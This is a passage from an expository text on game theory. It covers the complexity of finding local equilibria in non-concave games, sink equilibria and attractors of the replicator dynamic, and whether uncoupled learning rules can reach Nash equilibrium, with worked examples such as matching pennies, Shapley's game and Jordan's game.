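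The best profile in this game is not much better. It is at the edge, with x = 1 and y = 1 − 0.41δ, where each player can gain about 0.17δ². If δ is at most 1/2, there is no local equilibrium for any smaller ε, so existence is guaranteed only when ε is roughly as large as δ².

### How hard it is to find one

With one player, a first-order point is easy to approximate. Each gradient step raises the payoff, which is bounded, so the number of steps needed grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. With several players, one player's step can lower another's payoff, so there may be no quantity that every step raises.

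In a finite game, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own mixture, so the first-order and Nash conditions coincide. Finding a first-order equilibrium is therefore, in general, at least as hard as finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of a finite game. Linear programming solves finite zero-sum games, but Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding a local equilibrium of a non-concave zero-sum game is PPAD-complete when ε and δ are in the range where existence is guaranteed.

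Their proof relied on joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Such constraints can make even simple games hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the two players face different constraints of this kind, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. The status of games in which each player has a separate strategy set remained open until 2026, when several results settled it:

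- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness for games in which each player picks a list of numbers between 0 and 1.
- In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) showed that any algorithm that learns about the game only by evaluating the payoff and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in 1/ε or in the number of dimensions. This bound does not rest on an unproved assumption about PPAD.
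- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, extended PPAD-hardness to quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
- In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) showed that the problem is hard even in two dimensions, for CLS, the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. A grid search is quick in two dimensions unless the tolerance is tiny or the payoff very steep, so the hardness concerns those cases.

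The problem becomes tractable if the strategy sets are separate and one player's payoff is concave. The (x − y)² game is an example, because the minimiser's payoff is concave in y.

### Small deviations from a distribution

A distribution over profiles can be easier to find than a single profile. Cai and colleagues applied the Φ-equilibrium scheme to non-concave games, with Φ containing only rules that move a strategy by at most δ. The result is a local Φ-equilibrium. They studied three families of rules:

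| Rules in Φ | Example for a number from 0 to 1, with δ = 0.1 | Method | Gain per round that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in a fixed direction | Add 0.1, stopping at 1 | Gradient steps | Lδ²/2 |
| Steps towards a fixed strategy | Move a tenth of the way to 0.7 | Gradient steps | Lδ²/2 |
| Blends of finitely many small moves | Half of the first example and half of the second | Repeated random sampling | Lδ² |

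To see why gradient steps work for moves towards a fixed strategy w, let xₜ be a player's strategy in round t and gₜ the gradient there. Moving a fraction λ of the way to w gains at most

λ⟨gₜ, w − xₜ⟩ + Lδ²/2.

The sum of ⟨gₜ, w − xₜ⟩ over the rounds is the regret of a learner whose payoffs are linear, and with gradient steps it grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The average of the first term therefore tends to zero, leaving only Lδ²/2. In the (x − y)² game with δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees that after 1,600 rounds neither player could have gained more than 0.02 per round from any such move. The same guarantee for shifts takes 17,600 rounds.

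How a rule handles the boundary of the strategy set can matter a great deal. When a shift would take a strategy outside its set, the rules in the table move it to the nearest point inside, so it may slide along the boundary. Cai and colleagues show that if the strategy instead moves in a straight line and stops at the boundary, gradient steps can leave a regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

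These guarantees apply to the whole record of play, and in some games neither the final profile nor the average of the profiles is close to a first-order equilibrium. If Φ contains every move of length δ, achieving a tolerance that shrinks much faster than δ² is NP-hard even with a single player, because the solution would give the size of the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a network.

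Ruling out gains from small deviations does not protect the maximiser in the (x − y)² game. If both players choose 1 in every round, no shift of 0.1 gains more than 0.01, although a jump to 0 would gain 1. Cai and colleagues also allow large jumps, provided that Φ is a finite list of rules. The player weights each rule by the payoff that following it would have given, draws rules at random according to these weights, applies them one after another, and then picks at random one of the points visited. This extends the previous section's method, which applies a single rule repeatedly, to a random mixture of rules.

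Three jumps are enough to bring the average payoff in the (x − y)² game close to 1/4. If the maximiser's list contains "jump to 0" and "jump to 1", the average payoff must be at least the larger of the averages of y² and (1 − y)², up to the tolerance. That larger average is never below 1/4. If the minimiser's list contains "jump to 1/2", the average payoff is at most the average of (x − 1/2)², again up to the tolerance, and that average is never above 1/4. By the bound of Cai and colleagues, about 153,000 rounds are enough for a tolerance of 0.05 with 99 per cent certainty. The method is much less useful when nobody knows which jumps matter, as with a large neural network, because the computing time per round grows in proportion to the length of the list.

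### Expected variational inequalities

A variational inequality is the problem of finding a point that satisfies a condition like the one that defines first-order equilibrium. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, require the condition to hold only on average over a distribution of points. In a game, this means that for every player i and every rule φ in i's set, the average of

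⟨gᵢ(x), φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ⟩

is at most ε. The definition has no step size δ, because it uses the gradients directly.

If φ can be any linear rule, an algorithm based on Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method finds such a distribution in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and in log(1/ε). Cai and colleagues' methods take time polynomial in 1/ε, so their running time grows much faster as ε shrinks. Under such a distribution, a player who moves a fraction of at most δ/D of the way from xᵢ to φ(xᵢ) gains at most δε/D + Lδ²/2 on average, where D is the largest distance between two of that player's strategies.

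Approximate solutions exist even when the gradients are discontinuous, as long as the gradients are bounded and measurable and the rules in Φ share a limit on how fast they can change. Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient at each point with its average over a small ball around that point. The averaged gradient is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies as before.

However, the set of rules must be limited. If a rule can depend arbitrarily on the whole profile, it can send each profile to the point that best exploits that profile's gradients. Some profile in the distribution must then be an approximate first-order equilibrium, so the problem is PPAD-hard again. Randomising over profiles makes the problem easier only because a limited rule cannot respond to each profile separately. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Şeref Ahunbay, 2024) develops a related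 concept in which each deviation is a vector field, which assigns a direction of movement to every profile. Its algorithm depends on being able to compute fixed points.

A distribution can satisfy the averaged condition even if none of its profiles is a first-order equilibrium. In matching pennies, playing the four outcomes with equal probability is a solution, although at each outcome one player would gain by switching. In the (x − y)² game, the solutions include the mixed equilibrium, every profile with x = y, and any mixture of these, so the maximiser's average payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/4. It can fall to 0 because the maximiser is protected only against small moves. It cannot exceed 1/4 because the minimiser's payoff is concave, and a first-order guarantee for a concave payoff also covers large jumps.

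### A barrier to stable learning

Ideally, a learning rule would keep players at a first-order equilibrium if they start there, and move them towards one if they start anywhere else. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* that in some games no continuous learning rule can do both in a stable way, even if the players know the whole game.

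Their main example uses a function on a cube with coordinates between 0 and 1:

φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂.

Its slopes are z₂ − z₃, z₁ + z₃ − 1 and z₂ − z₁. The first-order condition holds only at the centre of the cube and along a closed loop of six edges, which runs from (0,0,0) through (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1) back to (0,0,0). On the first edge, at (t, 0, 0), the slopes are 0, t − 1 and −t. The last two are never positive, so any first-order gain would require moving the second or third coordinate below 0, which is not allowed.

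In the game, player 1 chooses a point x in the cube and player 2 chooses a point y in the same cube. Player 1's payoff is φ(x) plus half the squared distance between x and y, and player 2's payoff is the negative of this. Player 2 wants to match x, so x = y at every first-order equilibrium, and the gradient of player 1's payoff in x equals the gradient of φ there. The first-order equilibria are therefore the profiles in which both players choose the same point on the loop or both choose the centre.

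No continuous learning rule can leave every equilibrium where it is and, after some number of rounds N, bring every starting profile within 0.01 of an equilibrium. If such a rule existed, it could be applied N times to every point of a rubber sheet stretched across the loop of equilibria inside the space of profiles. The edge of the sheet would stay on the loop, and the sheet would not tear because the rule is continuous. The whole sheet would then lie within 0.01 of the loop. This is impossible, because a thin tube around a loop has a hole in the middle, and any sheet that spans the loop must cross it.

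Soleymani and colleagues prove this with cohomology, an algebraic method for detecting holes, including those of higher dimension. Their theorem applies to gradient steps, to methods with momentum or another limited form of memory, and to step sizes that change over time. It also rules out a common way to prove that a learning rule converges, which is to find a continuous quantity that is minimized exactly at the equilibria and falls at every step elsewhere.

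The theorem does not prevent players from finding an equilibrium, since both can choose (0,0,0). It does not cover rules that are random or discontinuous, that lead to one chosen equilibrium and abandon the others, or that keep moving around the loop. It also does not rule out convergence from every starting point if some starting points can take arbitrarily long. Gradient ascent on φ alone shows how stability can fail, because it leaves the centre fixed but moves away from it when started at some points arbitrarily close to it.

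The barrier does not apply to other games because their equilibria form a set without a hole. In the (x − y)² game, the first-order equilibria form a straight line. A rule that moves both players to the midpoint (x + y)/2 leaves every point on that line fixed and reaches the line in one step from any other point, although a player maximising (x − y)² would not want to follow it.

The barrier remains when the payoffs change slightly, so it holds for a positive-volume set of quadratic zero-sum games. It still holds when the target is the set of approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance. An earlier impossibility theorem for mixed equilibria of finite games also relied on a loop of equilibria, but in a degenerate game.

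## Sink equilibrium: a set of outcomes as the solution

Players who keep improving their own payoffs may never settle on one action profile, but they can end up confined to a small set of profiles. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) proposed treating such a set as the solution of the game.

### The preference graph

The preference graph of a finite game has one node for each action profile. An arrow runs from profile a to profile b if they differ in one player's action and that player earns more at b. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows, and which no arrow leaves.

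Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. From any profile, we can move to one that lies on a path from it but has no path back, if such a profile exists. The old profile is then permanently out of reach, so with finitely many profiles these moves must stop. At that point, every profile still within reach has a path back, and together these profiles form a sink equilibrium. The proof uses only each player's ranking of their own options, without a fixed-point theorem or randomising. If players take turns making improvements at random, they reach a sink with probability 1 and never leave it.

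No arrow leaves a pure Nash equilibrium, so it is a sink with one element. Many papers also include arrows in both directions between two profiles that give the moving player the same payoff. Under that convention, only a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who switched alone would get a lower payoff, is a one-element sink, because a tie lets play move to another profile.

An algorithm can find the sinks from a payoff table by first comparing every pair of profiles that differ in one player's action. Shapley's three-by-three game has 18 such pairs, and a game with ten players and two actions each has 5,120. A standard search then groups the profiles that can reach one another, and the groups with no outgoing arrow are the sinks. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph, as Biggar and Shames (2025) note in their survey *Preference graphs*, whereas finding a mixed Nash equilibrium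 from the same table is PPAD-complete.

The advantage disappears when a game is given by a short description instead of a table, as it must be when there are many players. Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2008 that even basic questions about sinks are PSPACE-complete for many compactly described games, which makes them at least as hard as NP-complete problems. A profile of many players can store the contents of a computer's memory, and profitable moves can carry out the steps of a program, so deciding whether play ever returns to a profile can amount to determining how a very long computation ends. *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (Mirrokni and Skopalik, 2009) extends the analysis to more kinds of games.

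### Matching pennies and Shapley's game

In matching pennies, the four profitable moves form a loop through all four outcomes, so the only sink is the whole game and no outcome is ruled out. The sink in rock–paper–scissors likewise contains all nine outcomes. According to Biggar and Shames, a two-player zero-sum game without ties has exactly one sink, which contains every outcome if the mixed equilibrium uses every action.

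Sink equilibrium makes a more precise prediction in Shapley's game, whose payoffs appear in the first section. The only sink is the loop of six profiles at which exactly one player wins. Arrows lead out of the three profiles where both players earn nothing, and none lead in. The mixed Nash equilibrium puts probability 1/9 on each of the nine profiles, so a third of the time it produces an outcome that both players want to leave. The sink excludes those outcomes, as does the correlated equilibrium that puts equal probability on the same six profiles.

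This result depends on how ties are treated. With payoffs of 0 and 1, the losing player on the loop earns 0 and would still earn 0 after switching to one of the empty profiles. If ties count as arrows in both directions, play can leave the loop and the sink grows to all nine profiles. Theorists usually avoid this with payoffs such as 2 for the winner, 1 for the loser and 0 for both players off the loop.

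### Better replies or best replies

Goemans and colleagues drew an arrow only when the new action was a best response. This restriction makes a difference in a version of matching pennies with doubled stakes and a third action, pass. A player who passes while the other shows a coin wins 1, and if both pass, nobody pays.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails | Column: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | −1, 1 |
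| **Row: tails** | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: pass** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

When both show a coin, the loser's best response is to turn the coin over and win 2. If only best responses are allowed, the players cycle through the four coin outcomes forever, so those four form one sink and pass–pass forms another. If any improving move is allowed, the loser may also pass and win 1. The other player's best response is then to pass too, and neither wants to leave pass–pass, which becomes the only sink. It is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed.

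Biggar and Shames use a game of this type to argue for counting every improvement. In fictitious play, the learning procedure that Shapley studied, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's average past play. It converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, so here it ends at pass–pass. Against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, showing a coin earns 0 on average and passing earns 1.

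### Learning as the meaning of a game

Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, argued that game theory should study where learning leads, whether or not that is a Nash equilibrium. On this view, a game turns a distribution of starting points into a distribution of long-run outcomes. They suggested using the sinks of the preference graph as a stand-in for those outcomes, which are very hard to compute directly.

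The main testing ground for this idea is the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology that is also the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. If a player uses action s with probability xₛ, that probability changes at the rate

xₛ · (expected payoff of s − the player's average payoff).

Actions that do better than average therefore become more likely, and an action with probability zero stays at zero. In matching pennies, let Row show heads with probability p and Column with probability q. Then p changes at the rate 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and q at the rate −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1). The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, so play circles the equilibrium forever without getting closer to it.

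An attractor is a set of mixed profiles that all nearby starting points approach at a uniform rate and that contains no smaller such set. In matching pennies, the only attractor is the whole space, just as the only sink is the whole game. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that in every game, each attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink, so a game has only finitely many attractors.

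The proof first shows that an attractor must contain a pure profile. The replicator dynamic preserves volume when measured in the payoffs that each action has accumulated, so it cannot shrink a region of fully mixed profiles into an attractor that stays away from the boundary. The attractor must therefore include profiles in which some action has probability zero. Repeating the argument in the smaller games on the boundary eventually leads to a pure profile. If an arrow leads from that profile to another, only one player mixes along the line between them, and the better action takes over, so an attractor that contains the first profile also contains the second. Following the arrows leads to a sink, and the attractor contains the whole sink.

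### Why sinks and attractors can differ

Biggar and Shames also put forward two stronger conjectures. The first is that each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor. The second is that an attractor consists of exactly the mixed profiles whose possible outcomes all lie in the sink. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) refutes both. The second still holds in several classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games, as *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves.

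Their counterexamples rely on what they call a local source. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices differ. Arrows lead from (0,0) to (0,1) and (1,0), but neither of these has an arrow to (1,1). Now suppose both players start by choosing 1 with the same small probability w. Both would gain by switching to 1, so the replicator dynamic raises both probabilities at the same rate, w(1 − w)(1 − 2w), toward 1/2, where (1,1) occurs a quarter of the time.

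If extra actions create paths from (0,1) and (1,0) back to (0,0), these three profiles can belong to a sink that excludes (1,1). An attractor that contains (0,0) must also contain the even mixture, which gives (1,1) positive probability. The attractor is therefore larger than the sink, which refutes the second conjecture. Here (0,0) is the local source, a profile inside the sink that every player would prefer to leave within the two-by-two game.

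With three players a local source can join two sinks. Suppose everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. From (0,0,0) the arrows lead only to profiles with a single 1, and no further, so there is no path to (1,1,1). If all three players choose 1 with probability w, however, w rises at the rate

w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 except at 1/2. Starting near 0, w rises to 1/2, and from any point just above 1/2 it rises to 1. An attractor that contains (0,0,0) must therefore contain the even mixture, and then (1,1,1). Biggar and Papadimitriou gave two of the players a third action each, which puts (0,0,0) in one sink and (1,1,1) in another, so any attractor that contains the first sink also contains the second. The conjecture also fails for two players, though they needed a longer chain of such paths to show it.

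Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, found an instability of this kind that does not depend on the replicator dynamic. Their game has three players with two actions each. Its only sink smaller than the whole game is unstable under follow-the-regularized-leader, a broad family of no-regret rules. Players can start arbitrarily close to the sink, with positive probability on every action, and still drift away.

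They also give a condition on the payoffs that prevents this. For any profile b in the set and any profile a outside it, each player has a gain, possibly negative, from switching alone at b to their action in a. If the sum of these gains is never positive, and no arrow leaves the set even when ties count as arrows, the mixed profiles that produce only outcomes in the set are stable and attract nearby play under the replicator dynamic. This is because these sums determine the rate at which the probability of each outside profile grows or shrinks.

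In Shapley's game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, Row earns 2 and Column earns 1 at (1,1). Moving towards the outside profile (2,3), Row would lose 1 by switching to 2 and Column would gain 1 by switching to 3, so the total is 0. The total is −1 towards (1,2) and −2 towards (3,1). The totals from the other five profiles on the loop are also zero or negative, so the loop is stable. In the game where players want their choices to differ, the total from (0,0) towards (1,1) is +2, so the condition fails.

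### Loops that attract

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, February 2026) proves that a sink consisting of a single loop, with exactly one arrow out of each profile, always gives an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the size of the payoffs. The attractor is the loop itself, including the mixtures along each arrow.

The proof first studies continuous-time fictitious play, where the calculations are linear. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays the one with the highest total. Between switches the totals grow at constant rates, so a matrix converts the totals at one switch into those at the next. Multiplying these matrices around a loop gives the change in the totals over one lap. The loop is stable if this product has a real eigenvalue above 1 that is larger in absolute value than all the others, and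 its eigenvector represents totals that lead players around the loop in the right order, with some time spent at every profile. This eigenvalue is the ratio of each lap's duration to that of the lap before. The test takes polynomial time in the size of the game and the length of the loop, and it also applies to loops that are not sinks.

In Shapley's game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the players spend about 2.55 times as long at each profile as at the previous one, so each lap takes about 273 times as long as the last. At the end of each stay, that profile accounts for 61 per cent of all play so far, so the players' average play never settles down. In matching pennies the ratio between successive stays is exactly 1, as it is for any loop of four profiles. Each lap takes as long as the one before, so the averages converge to the mixed equilibrium even though play itself does not.

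Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a loop is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, so the same test works for both. The test applies to a loop that is already known. It remains open whether there is a fast way to find a stable loop or to tell whether a game has one.

### Sets closed under best responses

Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different kind of set in 1991. Each player has a list of actions, and the lists are closed under best responses if each player's list contains all of that player's best responses to every belief in which the others play only actions on their own lists. The solution is a collection of closed lists that contains no smaller collection with the same property.

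Such lists always exist in a finite game, because the lists of all actions qualify and there are only finitely many ways to shorten them. They also always contain a mixed Nash equilibrium. If the players are restricted to their lists, Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of the smaller game. This is also an equilibrium of the full game, because all of each player's best responses are on their list.

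The solution can be larger than a sink because each player has a separate list of actions, and the solution includes every combination of them. In Shapley's game, following the best responses around the loop puts all three actions on each player's list, so the solution contains all nine profiles, including the three that both players want to leave.

In other games the lists are smaller than the sink. Suppose Column in matching pennies can also choose "tails with a fee", which counts as tails but costs Column half a coin. Plain tails is always better, so the fee option is never a best response, and the closed lists contain only heads and tails. But at heads–heads, Column gains by switching to the fee option, which turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 0.5. Row then switches to tails, and Column switches back to heads. The only sink therefore contains all six outcomes, including the two in which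 Column pays the fee. Under the replicator dynamic, the fee option vanishes from any starting point where every action has positive probability. The attractor is still the whole game, because the definition of an attractor also covers starting points where plain tails has probability zero.

### Patterns and payoffs

A player who knows the sink of Shapley's game still has to choose among three actions, since all three appear in it. The sink does show the order in which profiles follow one another and which outcomes players leave for good. This may be useful to an outside observer, but it is little help to someone who plays once. In a game like matching pennies, the sink does not exclude any outcomes.

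The preference graph also omits much of what determines long-run play. Abbadi and colleagues show four games that have the same graph and differ in a single payoff, yet learning leads to different parts of the strategy space. Biggar and Shames describe a nine-by-nine game by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in which improvements can lead from every profile to a pure equilibrium, so every sink is a single profile. But from some starting points, fictitious play follows a loop of 18 profiles forever.

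Defenders of sinks reply that mixed equilibria predict play less well. Under follow-the-regularized-leader rules, a mixed equilibrium that is not pure never attracts all nearby play, and more general results rule out any uncoupled dynamic that reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) add in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that players at a fully mixed equilibrium cannot tell whether their interests agree or conflict. For example, when both players toss fair coins, heads and tails have equal expected payoffs in matching pennies and also in a game where both players want to match. But near that point, play circles in the first game and usually moves to a pure equilibrium in the second.

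In a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993, the players sit in a circle, and each wants to choose a different side of a coin from the player before them. Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied an uneven version in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*. A player who matches the previous player earns 0, one who shows heads against tails earns 1, and one who shows tails against heads earns M, which is at least 1. If all three show the same side, they all earn 0. At the other six outcomes, one player earns 0, one earns 1 and one earns M, and only the player with 0 wants to switch. These switches connect the six outcomes in a loop, which is the only sink.

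In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and the three players' expected payoffs total 3M/(M + 1). For M = 7 this is 2.625, because about two-thirds of the time everyone shows the same side and earns nothing. On the loop the total is M + 1, which is 8 for M = 7. As M grows, the total on the loop grows without limit, but the Nash total stays below 3. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that for M of at least 7, the replicator dynamic converges to the loop from every fully mixed starting point, unless all three players start with the same probability of heads. The 2026 theorem on loops shows that the loop attracts nearby play for smaller M too.

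A correlated equilibrium also achieves a total of M + 1 in this game. A mediator picks one player at random to show heads and tells the other two to show tails, and nobody gains by disobeying. Learning gets the players to the same total without a mediator, but other sinks can be far worse than equilibrium. Goemans and colleagues defined the price of sinking as the ratio of the best possible total to the total at the worst sink. This ratio can be very large even in games where every Nash equilibrium achieves the best total.

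## Whether adaptive agents reach Nash equilibrium

Under the replicator dynamic, players can cycle through outcomes forever without approaching the mixed Nash equilibrium, and no-regret learning guarantees only the weaker correlated equilibrium concepts. Whether some other way of adjusting can bring players to Nash equilibrium in every game depends on what they know, what they remember and whether they may act at random.

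### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

An adjustment rule is uncoupled if the change in each player's strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic are uncoupled. Without this restriction, convergence is trivial in any game with a single equilibrium, because the players can calculate the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

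*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no smooth, deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rule that responds only to the current mixed strategies converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The theorem requires that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially. It does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

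One proof uses the even version of Jordan's coin game from the previous section, in which every mismatch pays 1. In its only equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time. Player 1's probability of heads must keep player 2 indifferent between heads and tails, so it depends on player 2's payoffs. If player 2 earned 1.5 instead of 1 for showing tails against heads, player 1 would have to show heads 40 per cent of the time, while the other two would still show heads half the time.

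A rule that converges in this altered game must leave player 1 at 40 per cent when the others are at 50. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 there in the original game. The same argument works for any probability near one half, and for each of the other players. So when only one player moves slightly away from one half, the rule does not return that player to it.

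This prevents convergence. In the three-by-three matrix of how strongly each player's rate of change responds to each player's probability, the diagonal entries, which describe players' responses to their own probabilities, are all zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to the total of its diagonal, so here they sum to zero. If every small disturbance died out exponentially, all the eigenvalues would have negative real parts and their sum would be negative.

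The theorem does not apply to some families of games, because players can infer something about the others' payoffs from their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, they can infer the opponent's payoffs completely. Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng showed in 2025 how to make play itself converge in these games, not only its average. Each player privately runs a no-regret algorithm and, in round t, plays the average of the algorithm's first t outputs. Because payoffs are linear, t times this round's payoffs minus t − 1 times last round's payoffs equals what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest private output, which is the input the algorithm needs. Play converges because the averages of no-regret play approach equilibrium in zero-sum games, and here the players play those averages.

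Extra memory helps less in general games. Sarah Toonsi and Jeff Shamma (2023) studied uncoupled gradient rules in which players keep track of additional quantities. They showed that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some such rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby, but every such rule fails to reach equilibrium in some other game.

### What randomness and memory restore

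Players who act at random can search until they hit an equilibrium. The difficulty is that no player can recognise one alone, because each can check only their own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, asked how much memory such a search needs when players see everyone's actions after each round. Remembering only the last round is not enough, as this game shows:

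| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure Nash equilibrium is (C,C). At each of the other eight profiles, exactly one player is playing a best response. That player must stay put, because they don't know the other player's payoffs, which might make the current profile the only pure equilibrium. So at most one player moves at a time. When only one player is at C, that player wants to leave, while the other stays at A or B. Play that starts at any other profile therefore never reaches (C,C).

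If players remember two rounds, a simple rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one:

1. If everyone has just repeated their action from the round before, and your action is a best response, play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose an action at random.

Once the players repeat a pure equilibrium, nobody moves again. Until then, there is always some chance that they will play one twice in a row. The same argument works if we replace "a best response" with "within ε of a best response" or "one of the player's k best actions". The rule then finds a pure ε-equilibrium or a satisficing equilibrium wherever one exists, whereas the guarantee for the top-k dynamic covers only nearly all large games. However, the players search at random, so with ten players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, the rule takes roughly a million rounds on average.

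For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell use blocks of K rounds. Players act at random until a block exactly repeats the one before it. Each player then treats the frequencies in the block as everyone's mixed strategies, and continues the cycle only if their own frequencies are nearly a best response to the others'. If any player's frequencies are not, the random search resumes. The players' individual long-run frequencies settle at an ε-equilibrium.

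These frequencies can be misleading. In matching pennies, the players might alternate between heads–heads and tails–tails. Each plays heads half the time, but Row wins every round. If each player separately adds small random delays, the two cycles drift apart, so the long-run distribution of outcomes also matches an ε-equilibrium.

Even then, a player's behavior in a given round need not be close to an equilibrium mixture, and no stationary uncoupled rule that uses only the last R rounds can guarantee that it will be in every game. Suppose everyone has played the same profile for R rounds. With some payoffs for the other players, that profile is the only equilibrium, so Row should keep playing the same action. With different payoffs for them, Row should mix. Row's own payoffs and the remembered history are the same in both cases, so the rule must have Row play the same way in both.

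Players who can store a record solve this problem. When a suitable block repeats, they save its action frequencies, stop updating the record and randomise independently from then on, using those frequencies as probabilities. The method is extremely slow. For a 0.2-equilibrium of a game the size of matching pennies, the general formula gives blocks of 40 rounds, and the probability that a random block repeats the previous one is about 10⁻²⁴.

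These methods depend on players being willing to try any action. Hart and Mas-Colell note that convergence fails in Jordan's game if players merely refuse to choose their currently worst action. Each player in that game has only two actions, so avoiding the worst means always playing the best, and best responses cycle.

### Testing beliefs, testing regret, and trial and error

Dean Foster and Peyton Young developed two procedures that resemble learning more closely. In hypothesis testing, which they published in 2003, players see one another's actions:

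1. Each player holds a hypothesis about how the others play and chooses a nearly best response to it.
2. Occasionally, a player starts a test and records the others' actions over many rounds.
3. If the record differs too much from the hypothesis, the player picks a new hypothesis at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

When every hypothesis is nearly correct, each player nearly best-responds to the others' actual play, so play is close to equilibrium and tests rarely fail. With suitable settings, the hypotheses are nearly correct most of the time. But a correct hypothesis sometimes fails a test by chance, and Hart and Mas-Colell point out that play therefore repeatedly moves away from equilibrium.

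Regret testing, from 2006, requires much less information. Players see only their own payoffs and need not even know that they have an opponent:

1. Each player uses one mixed strategy for a long block of rounds, but in a small random share of them tries an action chosen at random.
2. At the end of the block, the player compares the average payoff from each action's trials with the average payoff in the ordinary rounds.
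3. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

Foster and Young proved that regret testing produces ε-equilibrium play most of the time in two-player games. Germano and Lugosi extended the approach to almost all games with more players.

Young's trial-and-error learning (2009) is designed to reach pure equilibria. Each player has a mood and remembers a benchmark action and its payoff. A content player repeats the benchmark action but occasionally tries another, and adopts it if its payoff is higher. If a content player's payoff changes when they have not changed their action, they become hopeful after a rise or watchful after a fall, and repeat the action. If the payoff is still higher, it becomes the new benchmark payoff. If it is still lower, the player becomes discontent and tries actions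 at random until they accept one as the new benchmark. The probability of accepting an action can depend on its payoff.

These moods make pure equilibria last longer than other outcomes. A single experiment can be enough to leave a profile at which some player could gain by deviating. Leaving a pure equilibrium takes at least two experiments in quick succession, because one experiment gains the experimenter nothing and the others wait a round before reacting. When experiments are rare, the procedure therefore spends nearly all its time at pure equilibria, provided that the game has at least one and that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

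In 2012 Bary Pradelski and Young analysed a variant in games with no pure equilibrium. In their formula, how often each profile occurs in the long run depends on the players' total payoff there and on the largest gain any player could get by deviating. That gain is the smallest ε for which the profile is a pure ε-equilibrium, so the procedure trades off total payoff against stability.

| Procedure | What each player needs | What it achieves |
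|---|---|---|
| Two-round rule | Own payoff table, everyone's actions | Stops at a pure equilibrium if one exists |
| Repeated blocks with a stored record | Own payoff table, everyone's actions | Settles on an ε-equilibrium |
| Hypothesis testing | Own payoff table, everyone's actions | Close to equilibrium most of the time |
| Regret testing | Own payoffs received | ε-equilibrium most of the time |
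| Trial and error | Own payoffs received | Pure equilibrium most of the time, if one exists |

The tolerance ε matters when players see only their own payoffs. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that in this setting no finite-memory procedure can make the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria tend to 1 in almost all games that have them. However, a finite-memory procedure can play ε-equilibria in every round from some point on.

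### Moving only the dissatisfied players

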